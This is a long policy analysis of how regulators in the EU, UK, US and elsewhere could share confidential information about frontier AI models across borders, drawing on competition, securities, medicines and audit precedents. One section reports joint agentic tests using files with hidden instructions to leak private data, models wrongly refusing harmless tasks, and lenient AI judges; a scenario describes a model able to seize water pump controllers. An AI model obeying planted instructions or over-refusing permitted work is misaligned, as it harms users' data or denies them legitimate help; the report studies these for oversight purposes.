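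Much of the information sharing within the EU is compulsory. When a serious incident involves a high-risk system that the AI Office alone supervises, the Office must promptly send the relevant information to the authority in the provider's home country. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get documents through the national authorities that supervise AI products. Those authorities must also give competition officials any information of interest to them, so a company's safety file could help start a competition case.

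The fourth paragraph preserves authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation". It does not create a new right to warn anyone, so an official who wants to issue a warning needs to have that right under another provision.

Only the fifth paragraph deals expressly with countries outside the EU. The Commission and the member states may exchange confidential information with them if:

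- the exchange is necessary
- it respects the relevant international and trade agreements
- the recipient is a "regulatory authority"
- a confidentiality arrangement with the recipient guarantees adequate protection.

The paragraph does not require the Commission to get the company's consent or even to notify it. It also does not oblige the Commission to share anything, however great the danger. It does not limit what the recipient may do with the information, so the arrangement has to set those limits. For information that the AI Office collects under its newer powers over AI systems, such as the power to inspect, Article 75a(8) adds that officials may use it only for the purpose of the AI Act.

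### Does the EU have such an arrangement for AI?

By early December 2026, the EU had published no arrangement for exchanging confidential information about AI under Article 78(5). The closest thing to one is a November 2024 agreement with Singapore. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists information exchange first among the areas of cooperation. But it describes sharing expertise and good practice, and mentions no guarantee of confidentiality. Of the two Singaporean partners, the Infocomm Media Development Authority is a regulator, but Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a university research centre and would not obviously count as a regulatory authority.

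The EU and the UK could include confidentiality terms in a planned digital partnership. Shepherd (2026), in *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*, reports that they plan to launch the partnership in 2027 and that it could cover AI safety, although they have not settled the details. The two held a summit on 20 November 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) describes them as "like-minded, strategically important partners".

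The UK would need to choose the recipient carefully. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. A strict reader of Article 78(5) would conclude that AISI is not a regulatory authority. The Commission could answer that the phrase covers any public body that helps a government regulate, but an official who might be personally liable for a leak would want more certainty.

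### What American states and the testing institutes may pass on

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services may send reports of critical safety incidents, and reports from covered employees, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients. Before sending a report, the attorney general or the Office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security.

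The quarterly summaries of internal risk are not on the list of reports that officials may send. Within the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with a specific need to know may read them. All these documents are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist or a rival developer cannot get them through a records request. California could still help a foreign regulator indirectly by sending an incident report to the federal government, which could then warn an ally under federal rules.

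New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and does not appear to authorize sharing confidential information with foreign regulators either. The state's Department of Financial Services, which houses the new AI office, has long exchanged information about banks with supervisors abroad. That experience would be useful if the legislature authorized similar exchanges about AI developers, but the banking rules do not cover them.

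The British and American testing institutes' freedom to share confidential information depends mainly on their agreements with developers. They can exchange detailed findings when the developer consents, as they did in their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024. The American center is also subject to the federal law on trade secrets, and the unpublished federal framework may add further limits.

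British law sometimes excuses a breach of confidence in the public interest, so AISI might lawfully warn another country about a grave danger even if the developer objected. But it would risk losing its access to models, which already looks fragile. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might not get to test the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November. But because developers can shut it out, AISI has a strong interest in learning what foreign regulators know, and little freedom to offer anything in return.

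The British and Canadian institutes are to share information on the risks and capabilities of frontier models, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests, under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced in October. The announcement doesn't explain what happens when the information belongs to a developer.

### How other regulators do it

EU competition authorities have the broadest power to share confidential information. Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission and the national authorities, without the company's consent, send each other any fact or document, confidential or not, and use it as evidence. The recipient may use the material only to apply competition law, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. It also cannot use the material to imprison anyone if the sender's law has no penalties for individuals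 similar to those in the recipient's law.

This works because all the authorities apply the same EU law and answer to the same court. The Commission is more cautious with other countries. Its competition agreement with Switzerland, in force since December 2014, lets each side pass on confidential evidence without the company's consent when both are investigating the same or related conduct. But neither side may pass on what a company confessed in return for leniency unless the company agrees.

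The EU's older competition agreement with the United States contains no such gateway, so officials rely on waivers. Companies that need approval for a merger in several countries often sign a waiver that lets the authorities discuss their confidential files with one another, because the companies want consistent decisions at about the same time. A frontier developer might sign a similar waiver to avoid running the same safety test for three governments. It would be much less likely to sign one that exposed a danger it had concealed, so waivers can supplement a gateway but not replace it.

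Securities regulators have built the largest network. Their international organisation, IOSCO, adopted a multilateral memorandum in 2002, which about 130 authorities have since signed. Before joining, an authority must show a screening group that its national law lets it obtain bank, share-dealing and other records and send them abroad. Some countries changed their laws to qualify. Members made 56 requests under the memorandum in 2003, 526 in 2006 and more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

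The growth in requests shows that regulators find the system useful and are willing to trust it, but not how well they keep the secrets they receive. A similar system for AI regulators would start much smaller, because few authorities have the necessary powers. A screening group that applied IOSCO's standard today would probably admit the AI Office but reject the British and American institutes, which cannot force a company to hand over records.

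Medicines regulators handle the information most similar to an AI developer's files, such as unpublished test results and manufacturing methods. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its EU counterparts have exchanged confidential information since 2003. Under the FDA's rules, a foreign authority must first state in writing that it has the legal power to protect the information, and promise not to disclose it without permission. The FDA can then share confidential commercial information without the company's consent if doing so would serve public health.

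Trade secrets had stricter protection, and for years the FDA removed them from the inspection reports it sent to Europe unless the owner agreed. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2012 for foreign governments that can show they protect such secrets. In 2017, 14 years after their first arrangement, the EU and the FDA signed a commitment that let the FDA send complete reports. It took that long even though both sides regulate the same products and had dealt with each other for decades. AI regulators that want full exchange by 2030 should start with a limited arrangement soon.

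### The parts of a sound sharing rule

An AI law could combine features of all these systems:

| Part | Possible term in an AI law | Working model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | The recipient uses the information only to assess or reduce the risk named in the covering letter | Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 |
| Equivalent secrecy | The recipient shows in writing that its law protects the information and punishes officials who leak it | FDA commitments |
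| Consent to onward transfer | The recipient asks the source authority before giving the information to anyone else | IOSCO memorandum and FDA commitments |
| Notice to the company | The company has a week to object, unless notice would endanger people or an investigation | Merger waivers and the EU's rules on disclosing files |
| Security standard | Named readers, encrypted storage, a deletion date and prompt reports of any breach | Agreements on classified information |
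| Freedom-of-information exemption | The recipient refuses public requests, and tells the source if a court demands the information | SB 53 and the IOSCO memorandum |
| Emergency route | A duty officer sends a short warning at once and completes the formalities afterwards | Rapid alerts about defective medicines |

Notifying the company is the most debatable part. Competition and securities regulators often share evidence without telling the company, because a suspect who knew could destroy documents. AI regulators will more often share documents that the company itself supplied, so notifying it seldom reveals anything sensitive. Notice also lets the company correct mistakes, for instance by explaining that it has already removed the dangerous ability.

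An EU procedure could serve as a template. During formal proceedings against a model provider, the Commission must notify the owner of information before disclosing anything the owner considers confidential. The owner has one week to object. If it does, the Commission may issue a reasoned decision and must then wait at least another week before disclosing the information. The process would take at least two weeks, which is acceptable for sharing a training plan but far too slow when a model is helping someone attack hospitals.

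The rule therefore needs an emergency route. Medicines authorities already send each other rapid alerts about defective batches, and aim to issue the most serious ones within 24 hours. An AI alert could state what the model can do, who is at risk and what they should do first. The law should protect officials who send such warnings in good faith, because a cautious lawyer could otherwise delay a warning until it was too late to help.

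The purpose limit also needs careful wording. If the recipient may use the information only to "apply AI law", a country with no AI law could not use it at all. A limit based on the risk would let the British authorities use a developer's secrets to warn a water company, but not to negotiate a cheaper contract with the developer.

### Warning the UK about a dangerous capability

Suppose the AI Office has obtained an internal test report about a model already on sale in Europe. The report shows that the model, given a particular set of tools, can take control of a pump controller that many British water companies use. The Office wants to warn AISI and has no sign that AISI already knows about this.

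Officials would first divide the report by type of information. The tools and the company's testing method are probably trade secrets. The names of three engineers are personal data, which the Office can delete. The steps of the attack are security-sensitive. Nothing in the report is classified yet.

They would then check whether they may use the report for this purpose. The Office obtained it to assess systemic risk in the EU, where water companies may use the same controller. The Office could reasonably argue that AISI's testers would help it understand that risk. A warning sent only to protect people in Britain would be harder to justify as part of applying an EU law. It would be even harder to justify if officials had found the report during an inspection under Article 75a, because the report's use would then be expressly limited.

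Article 78(5) would probably not let the Office send the report itself, because no AI confidentiality arrangement with the UK has been published and AISI may not be a regulatory authority. Sending the report instead to a British body with legal powers over water supplies would resolve the doubt about AISI's status, but not the lack of a published arrangement.

A lawyer could argue that the existing agreement on classified information is itself a confidentiality arrangement. The Commission would then classify the report and send it to cleared British officials. No court has tested this argument. One weakness is that the agreement protects information a government has classified, and does not obviously override a company's right to have its trade secrets kept from other governments. The Office could strengthen the argument by sending only the security-sensitive part of the report.

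The quickest solution may be for the Office to ask the company to consent to a transfer to AISI, for testing and defence only, or to send AISI the report directly. The company has already given the Office the report, so the request reveals little. It might agree the same afternoon, because refusing would look very bad if someone later attacked a British water supply.

If the company refuses or does not answer, the Office can still write a warning that contains no secrets. EU courts treat information as a professional secret if only a few people know it, its disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest in keeping it secret deserves protection. The third condition helps the Office. A company has a legitimate interest in hiding its testing tools, but hardly in hiding the fact that its product can stop a pump. The warning might read:

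> A general-purpose AI model now on sale can take control of this type of pump controller over a network. Operators should disconnect it from the internet and check their access logs. Please do not forward this message without our agreement.

The Office should name the model if it can, because AISI could then buy access and test it. Naming the model would harm the company more and make a legal challenge more likely, so officials would have to record why the danger justified naming it. They could leave the name out of the first message and add it after giving the company a few hours to respond.

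The weakness in the controller is a flaw in another manufacturer's product, so it isn't the AI developer's secret in the usual sense. National cybersecurity teams regularly tell manufacturers and foreign colleagues about such flaws, so the Office could also ask a team in one member state to notify the manufacturer and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, without mentioning any AI model. The British would learn how to protect this controller, but not that a model on sale can find such weaknesses.

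After receiving the warning, AISI could refuse a public request for the message, because British freedom-of-information law has exemptions for confidential information from foreign governments and international organisations. It would have to ask the Office before telling the American center. It could approach the developer directly, but developers are free to refuse its requests.

With a proper arrangement in force, the Office could send the relevant pages within an hour and tell the company at the same time. Under present law, it can probably send a useful warning on the first day, but AISI would have to rediscover how the attack works, which could take weeks. The Office would be in an even weaker position if the model were unreleased, because the developer could dispute the Office's right to have the report at all.

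### What companies fear, and what has happened

Hackers have stolen confidential information from regulators. In December 2020, they stole documents about Covid-19 vaccines from the European Medicines Agency. Some appeared online a few weeks later, and the agency found that someone had altered part of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in the vaccines. In 2016, hackers stole unpublished company announcements from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used them to make more than $4 million.

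A regulator's own insiders can also leak confidential information. Former employees of the American audit regulator joined the accounting firm KPMG and obtained secret lists of the audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

In none of these cases did the leak happen because one regulator had sent a file to another. But every extra copy gives thieves another target. If each regulator had a 2% chance a year of losing a given file, ten regulators with copies would have about an 18% chance that at least one of them lost it:

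1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that the regulators' risks are independent. It is still a good reason to send a page of conclusions instead of the full report, and never to send weights. When a foreign examiner needs to see the full report, it is safer to invite them to read it at the Office than to send a copy.

Companies also worry that a foreign government will pass their methods to a rival in that country. In 2018 the US Trade Representative reported complaints that officials in China had demanded sensitive technical details when companies applied for licences, and that some of this information had reached competitors. Many companies complained anonymously because they feared retaliation, so outsiders could not check their claims. The worry applies to friendly countries too, since many governments now invest in domestic AI companies. Any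 assessment of whether a country protects confidential information adequately should therefore consider both its secrecy law and who else in its government could see the information.

Some partners will fail that test, but a regulator could still send them a narrow warning about a common danger, because it contains nothing a rival could use.

A further objection is that sharing forced answers can harm both the defendant and the prosecution in a criminal case. A developer may have to answer questions in one country that its employees could refuse to answer in another. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), a federal appeals court threw out two London bankers' convictions for manipulating an interest rate. British regulators had forced the bankers to testify and then shown their testimony to a man who became an important witness in the American trial. The court held that the US Constitution forbids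 the use of forced testimony even when a foreign government compelled it.

A rule on information sharing between AI regulators could avoid this by banning the use of compelled answers against individuals. Prosecutors would have to request evidence through criminal cooperation treaties, which have their own safeguards. The ban would sometimes make it harder to convict someone who deserved it. But the main purpose of sharing is to prevent harm, and engineers will speak more openly to safety officials if foreign prosecutors cannot use their answers against them.

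Finally, companies may tell regulators less if they expect the information to be shared abroad. There is some evidence for this from banking. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises large American banks, revealed that hackers had been reading its officials' emails. JPMorgan Chase and BNY then reportedly cut back the information they sent it electronically. The banks were reacting to poor security rather than to sharing, but a developer that distrusted a foreign agency's security could well send less to a regulator that shares information with that agency.

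Sharing information abroad should discourage disclosure less where the law compels an answer, since a provider that withholds information from the AI Office risks a fine. It could seriously discourage voluntary disclosures, including what engineers say in informal talks and almost everything AISI receives. A regulator can limit the damage by telling companies in advance which kinds of information it may share, with whom and why, and by asking for consent before sharing anything they volunteered. Switzerland and the EU already ask for consent before sharing confessions in competition cases, because a company might not confess if it expected its confession to be sent abroad.

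## Investigating developers based in another country

A sharing agreement only helps if some authority already has the information. For many AI projects, no authority outside the developer's home country does. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, as are most of their staff and computers. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that, of the computing power in the large AI clusters it had identified, the US had about three-quarters and China about 15%. An official in Brussels or Nairobi who wants to see a training log will usually have to get it from another continent.

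### Making rules for a foreign company and collecting evidence abroad

A country may have the power to regulate a foreign company but not to investigate it abroad. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state has wide freedom to apply its laws to events abroad but may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The AI Act can therefore bind any provider that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the provider is. But AI Office officials cannot enter a data centre in Texas or compel an engineer there to answer questions unless American law lets them.

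Officials can instead write to the company, as they did to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's break-ins, and rely on it to provide the documents. If it leaves something out, officials in Brussels cannot go to the company to look for it.

Regulators can more easily obtain files stored abroad if a company's staff can open them from a European office. In April 2024, Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and demanded employees' emails stored on servers in China. Nuctech objected that Chinese law forbade it to comply. The president of the EU's General Court declined to suspend the demand, and Nuctech's appeal failed in 2025. These were interim rulings under foreign subsidy rules rather than AI law, but inspectors at an AI developer's Dublin office could make the same argument to obtain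 logs stored on a server in California.

A developer can receive conflicting orders from two governments. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese developer that gave the AI Office such data without that approval might face a penalty at home, so the Office would probably need the Chinese government's agreement as well as the company's.

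### The authorised representative

Under Article 54 of the AI Act (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, whom officials can contact, before it places a general-purpose model on the market. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. Friedl (2025) notes that the EU uses the same mechanism in its laws on data protection, online platforms and medical devices.

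The representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on sale and must give the AI Office whatever the Office needs to establish compliance. Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative, reads the first information requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have appointed a representative by now.

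If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the Office why. This could give officials an early warning, but the representative would lose a paying client, and the Office would lose its contact just as a case began. The representative also risks little by staying silent, because Article 101 allows fines on providers but does not mention representatives. EU law on medical devices is stricter and makes the representative liable for defective devices if the manufacturer has neglected its duties.

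The required file describes a model on sale and does not have to include the developer's work programme, raw logs or unfinished versions. A company in California that uses a model only internally and sells nothing in Europe does not have to appoint a representative.

A company with no European office can also resist a fine for a long time. In 2022 France's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company, €20 million for collecting people's photographs from the internet without a legal basis. The authority added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it had complied.

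### Market access as leverage

Unlike Clearview, the leading AI developers have a lot of business in Europe to lose. Christoph explains that under Article 93 the Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If a developer earned $100 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, the maximum fine would be $3 billion, but losing the European market would cost it $20 billion a year. European customers would also lose the model, so the threat of removing it from the market is credible only when the danger is serious.

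Article 93 also lets the Commission make a provider's promises legally binding if they address a systemic risk, but the provider has to offer them first. A developer under pressure could promise to report every escape by a model from a test environment at its American laboratories, including unreleased models. The Office would then receive information that it might have no power to demand.

Officials cannot make a developer withdraw a model from Europe if it has never offered the model there. They would have to threaten its other products, and Article 93 does not clearly allow them to restrict one model because the company will not discuss another. A legislature could give them that power by making market access depend on how open a company is about its research.

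### Help from the developer's home country

A regulator can ask an authority in the developer's country to collect evidence for it. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 lets the Federal Trade Commission do this for foreign agencies whose cases resemble its own consumer protection work. The Commission must consider, among other things, whether the foreign agency would help it in return. This assistance would be useful mainly against a developer that had deceived its customers, as in the Commission's own cases.

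The home authority also has to be able to get the evidence. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models only with the developer's agreement, so it could not force a developer to hand over records for EU regulators. China's government holds more files on planned research because of its ethics reviews, but it has no duty to share them.

In a joint inspection, officials from both countries visit the developer together. The authority in the developer's home country provides the legal power, and the visiting officials can ask their own questions. They could see how a developer isolates a model that it has never released. However, the home authority can refuse the visit or steer it away from sensitive projects.

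The least intrusive option is to rely on another authority's findings. Under a 2017 agreement, American and European medicines regulators accept each other's factory inspections. The Americans first assessed the inspectorate of every EU member state, finishing in 2019. But reliance can spread one regulator's mistakes. The American aviation regulator delegated much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and European officials largely accepted the American certification. After two crashes killed 346 people, the Europeans did their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI regulator should therefore ask whether a foreign institute tested a model itself or only read the developer's report.

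| Tool | What it can obtain about a model never offered in the regulator's market | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | Almost nothing | The duty to appoint one begins with a model for the EU market |
| Market access | Whatever the developer agrees to reveal to protect its other sales | The law may not link the two |
| Request to the home authority | Anything that authority can lawfully collect and share | It may lack the power or the will |
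| Joint inspection | Direct sight of the model, its logs and its surroundings | The home government must consent |
| Reliance on foreign findings | Conclusions, sometimes with supporting evidence | The regulator may be unable to check them |

### How American inspectors gained access to Chinese audit firms

The best-documented attempt to obtain such access concerns accounting. After the Enron and WorldCom frauds, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms, including foreign ones, that audit companies listed in the US. Chinese companies raised money on American stock markets, but for years China did not let the PCAOB inspect audit firms there.

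Chinese officials objected on grounds of sovereignty and state secrecy. In 2011 the SEC, the American securities regulator, demanded the audit papers of a Chinese software company accused of fraud, and Deloitte's Shanghai firm refused, citing Chinese law. The SEC then brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks. Four of the affiliates paid $500,000 each in 2015 to settle. A 2013 agreement on sharing documents for investigations did not open the firms to regular inspection. As late as 2021, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Designates China and Hong Kong Unavailable for Audit Investigations*, the PCAOB had never completed a full inspection of a firm headquartered in mainland China.

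In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $310 million of sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), explains that the Board must determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting local audit firms completely. If so, companies that use those firms must make extra disclosures, and the SEC must ban trading in their shares if the lack of access lasts long enough, originally three consecutive years.

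The PCAOB (2021) formally found in December 2021 that authorities in mainland China and Hong Kong were blocking its work. This put hundreds of Chinese companies at risk of being removed from American exchanges, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. In April 2022 China proposed dropping a rule requiring its own officials to lead inspections, and in August the two sides signed an agreement.

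More than 30 American staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong. TMTPost reports that they chose KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm without consulting the Chinese government. They saw complete audit papers, kept the information they needed and interviewed the staff involved. On 15 December the PCAOB (2022) declared that it had full access for the first time, and credited the leverage Congress had given it. An official *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) said that compliance had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". Later that month, Congress shortened the deadline from three years to two.

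The PCAOB published the first inspection reports in May 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits they examined and in three of the four PwC audits. That November, the Board fined three firms and four individuals in China a total of $7.9 million. Much of the money came from PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests. In April 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million for similar cheating, so foreign inspections can also uncover misconduct in a friendly country.

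The PCAOB made no new finding of obstruction in 2023 or 2024, and the law still provides for a trading ban. But access also depends on US politics. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate dropped the provision.

The threat of a trading ban is the most plausible reason China changed its policy, because years of requests had failed and agreement came within two years of the statute. But the threat had little force against companies willing to leave American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. China could therefore wait until some of the most sensitive companies had left before opening the audit papers of those that stayed. An AI developer could similarly keep its most sensitive model out of a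 market that demanded inspection.

An AI law could copy the US audit law by banning sales from any country that has blocked foreign examiners for two years. This would be riskier for the EU than the audit law was for the US, because American investors could buy other shares, whereas European businesses would have few substitutes for the best American models.

### Did access improve the audits?

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the US whose auditors were in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections with those whose auditors were in countries that did not. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed noticeably before the inspection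 programme began.

That earlier similarity makes it more likely that access caused the improvement. But governments chose whether to admit the inspectors, and countries that refused may have differed in other ways that affected their audits. The study measures the effect of being open to inspection, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors taking more care because they expected a visit.

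The PCAOB inspects foreign auditors because they have clients listed in the US, but they also have local clients. In *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (2020), Nemit Shroff compared these local clients before and after the PCAOB published a report on their auditor, using companies with other auditors as a control group. The companies with inspected auditors raised more outside finance and invested more. This suggests that lenders and investors trusted their accounts more, although the result is not a direct measure of audit quality.

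Aobdia and Shroff found in *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017) that inspected foreign auditors also benefited, gaining 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published their inspection reports. An AI developer might win customers abroad if foreign examiners had checked its work. But AI examiners have no standard for a safe research project comparable to the standards accountants have agreed for a good audit.

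### Joint tests by the network of institutes

The main international group of AI testers has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. The group was formed in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network's new focus on the science of testing.

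The network has published three joint tests. In the first, members compared methods by running the same model on two testing platforms, according to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. The second, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), examined safeguards in languages including Cantonese and Telugu.

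The third covered AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for nine languages. For the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, the testers gave two models 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly harmful, and others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send someone's private data to a stranger. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%.

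The failures in these figures include refusals of harmless tasks and some technical errors, as well as dangerous behaviour. The testers ran each combination of model and language only once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

The network also tried using two other AI models as judges. One disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. They disagreed with the reviewers most in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Because the AI judges were usually more lenient than the reviewers, a regulator that relied on one abroad could get a misleadingly reassuring result.

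Britain led a separate part of the third test, on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But some members depended on others to run the models, and an authority that cannot repeat a test has to trust the one that ran it. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the published roles of all ten members. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks with simulated tools, but the records do not show that Kenya or Canada ran any model in any exercise. The reports may leave out some work, and both countries may have chosen their roles.

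The exercise needed little confidential information. Most of the fraud and leak tasks came from public datasets, the tools were simulated, and the report does not name the models. The exercise shows that institutes can agree on methods across borders, which would make their findings easier to compare and rely on, but it does not test whether they could exchange a developer's secrets during an investigation.

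Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators (AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency about tests but would withhold dangerous details such as datasets on biological weapons. That position does not settle how to send those details to the few foreign officials who need them.

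### Washington, Dublin and Beijing

The US government has been reluctant to let foreign officials supervise American technology companies. In February 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose regulations or fines burden these companies. That December, the State Department barred Thierry Breton from entering the country. Breton, a former EU commissioner, had promoted the EU's law on online platforms. American officials still take part in the network of institutes, but NIST says in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that they will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there.

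In September 2026 this reluctance affected the testing of unreleased models. The White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's institute tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). By 11 October the White House had withdrawn its request that developers hold the models back, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites The Telegraph. Britain had done nothing to lose its access, so any plan that relies on these tests should allow for another interruption.

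Smaller groups of countries, such as Britain and Canada, also cooperate. Singapore and South Korea jointly tested whether agents could do routine office work without leaking data, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

The International AI Summit in Dublin on 14 October added little for investigators. The Irish government organised it to showcase innovation, and industry executives dominated the programme (Carolan (2026), *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland's Big AI Branding Bash*). The summit produced the six-point Dublin Declaration (Kitson (2026), *Dublin declares AI is a good thing*), which was presented as a "shared vision" for AI in Europe (Carolan (2026)). As a political declaration, it cannot release officials from a legal duty of secrecy. EU leaders planned to discuss international cooperation on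 AI at a separate Dublin meeting on 13 November (The Brussels Times (2026), *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week*).

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement gave officials a way to exchange a developer's test results.

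| Channel | What it offers | Can it carry confidential company information? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Common methods and joint tests | Only if the developer consents |
| UK–Canada partnership | Information on risks, possible staff exchanges | The announcement creates no power to share it without consent |
| Article 78(5) of the AI Act | A legal basis for EU exchanges with foreign regulators | Yes, but the EU has published no AI arrangement |
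| US SAFE WEB Act | American evidence for foreign agencies | Yes, in cases similar to US consumer protection |
| Dublin Declaration | Political aims | No |
| US–China dialogue of 2024 | Talks between officials | No |

### When is reciprocal access stable?

A government benefits from seeing research in other countries because it can prepare for dangers that start there. But if foreigners see its own developers' research, secrets may leak or a rival may catch up. Each government may therefore want access to other countries' research without giving access to its own.

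Suppose that access to the other country's research is worth 3 points a year to each of two countries, and that granting access costs 1. In each cell, country A's result comes first:

| | B grants access | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A grants access** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the countries choose only once, each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 although both could have had 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

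Repeating the choice every year can make openness stable. Suppose each country grants access until the other refuses, and then refuses permanently. Let δ be the value a government places on next year's points compared with this year's. Continued openness is worth 2/(1 − δ), while cheating brings 3 points once and nothing afterwards. Openness is the better choice if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

Most governments value next year at more than a third of this year. But cheating may go unnoticed, because a country can hide one project while showing visitors the others. If it collects 3 points a year for three years before the other side finds out, the condition becomes δ³ ≥ 1/3, so δ, the value of next year relative to this year, must be at least 0.69. A government that expects the next two years to decide who leads in AI may value later years too little to meet that condition.

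A penalty for refusing access can work even if countries give little weight to future benefits. If refusal reduces a country's payoff by 2 points through lost trade, granting access becomes its better choice whatever the other country does. The American audit law put this kind of pressure on China, but such pressure works only if the country imposing the penalty has a market the other side cannot easily replace.

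Reciprocity is harder when one side has little research to show. Suppose access to European developers is worth only half a point to the US. If the drawbacks of openness stay the same, the US is half a point worse off each year under mutual openness than under mutual refusal, so repeating the exchange gives it no reason to cooperate. Europe would have to offer something else, such as easier access to its market. Britain can offer its testing skills. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release, and such findings give American developers a reason to cooperate.

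The audit firms that gained customers after inspection are evidence that openness can do more good than harm, contrary to the argument for secrecy. A foreign examiner may also find a danger that everyone at home has missed. The harm from openness depends on what is shared, since a list of escapes from test environments would help a rival far less than a new training method would. Governments could start by exchanging incident reports, and add visits to laboratories once they trust each other's security. For research with military uses, openness may be too harmful for any such agreement.

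A country could also satisfy an agreement by showing visitors only its harmless projects. The visiting regulator should therefore choose what it examines, as the PCAOB did in Hong Kong.
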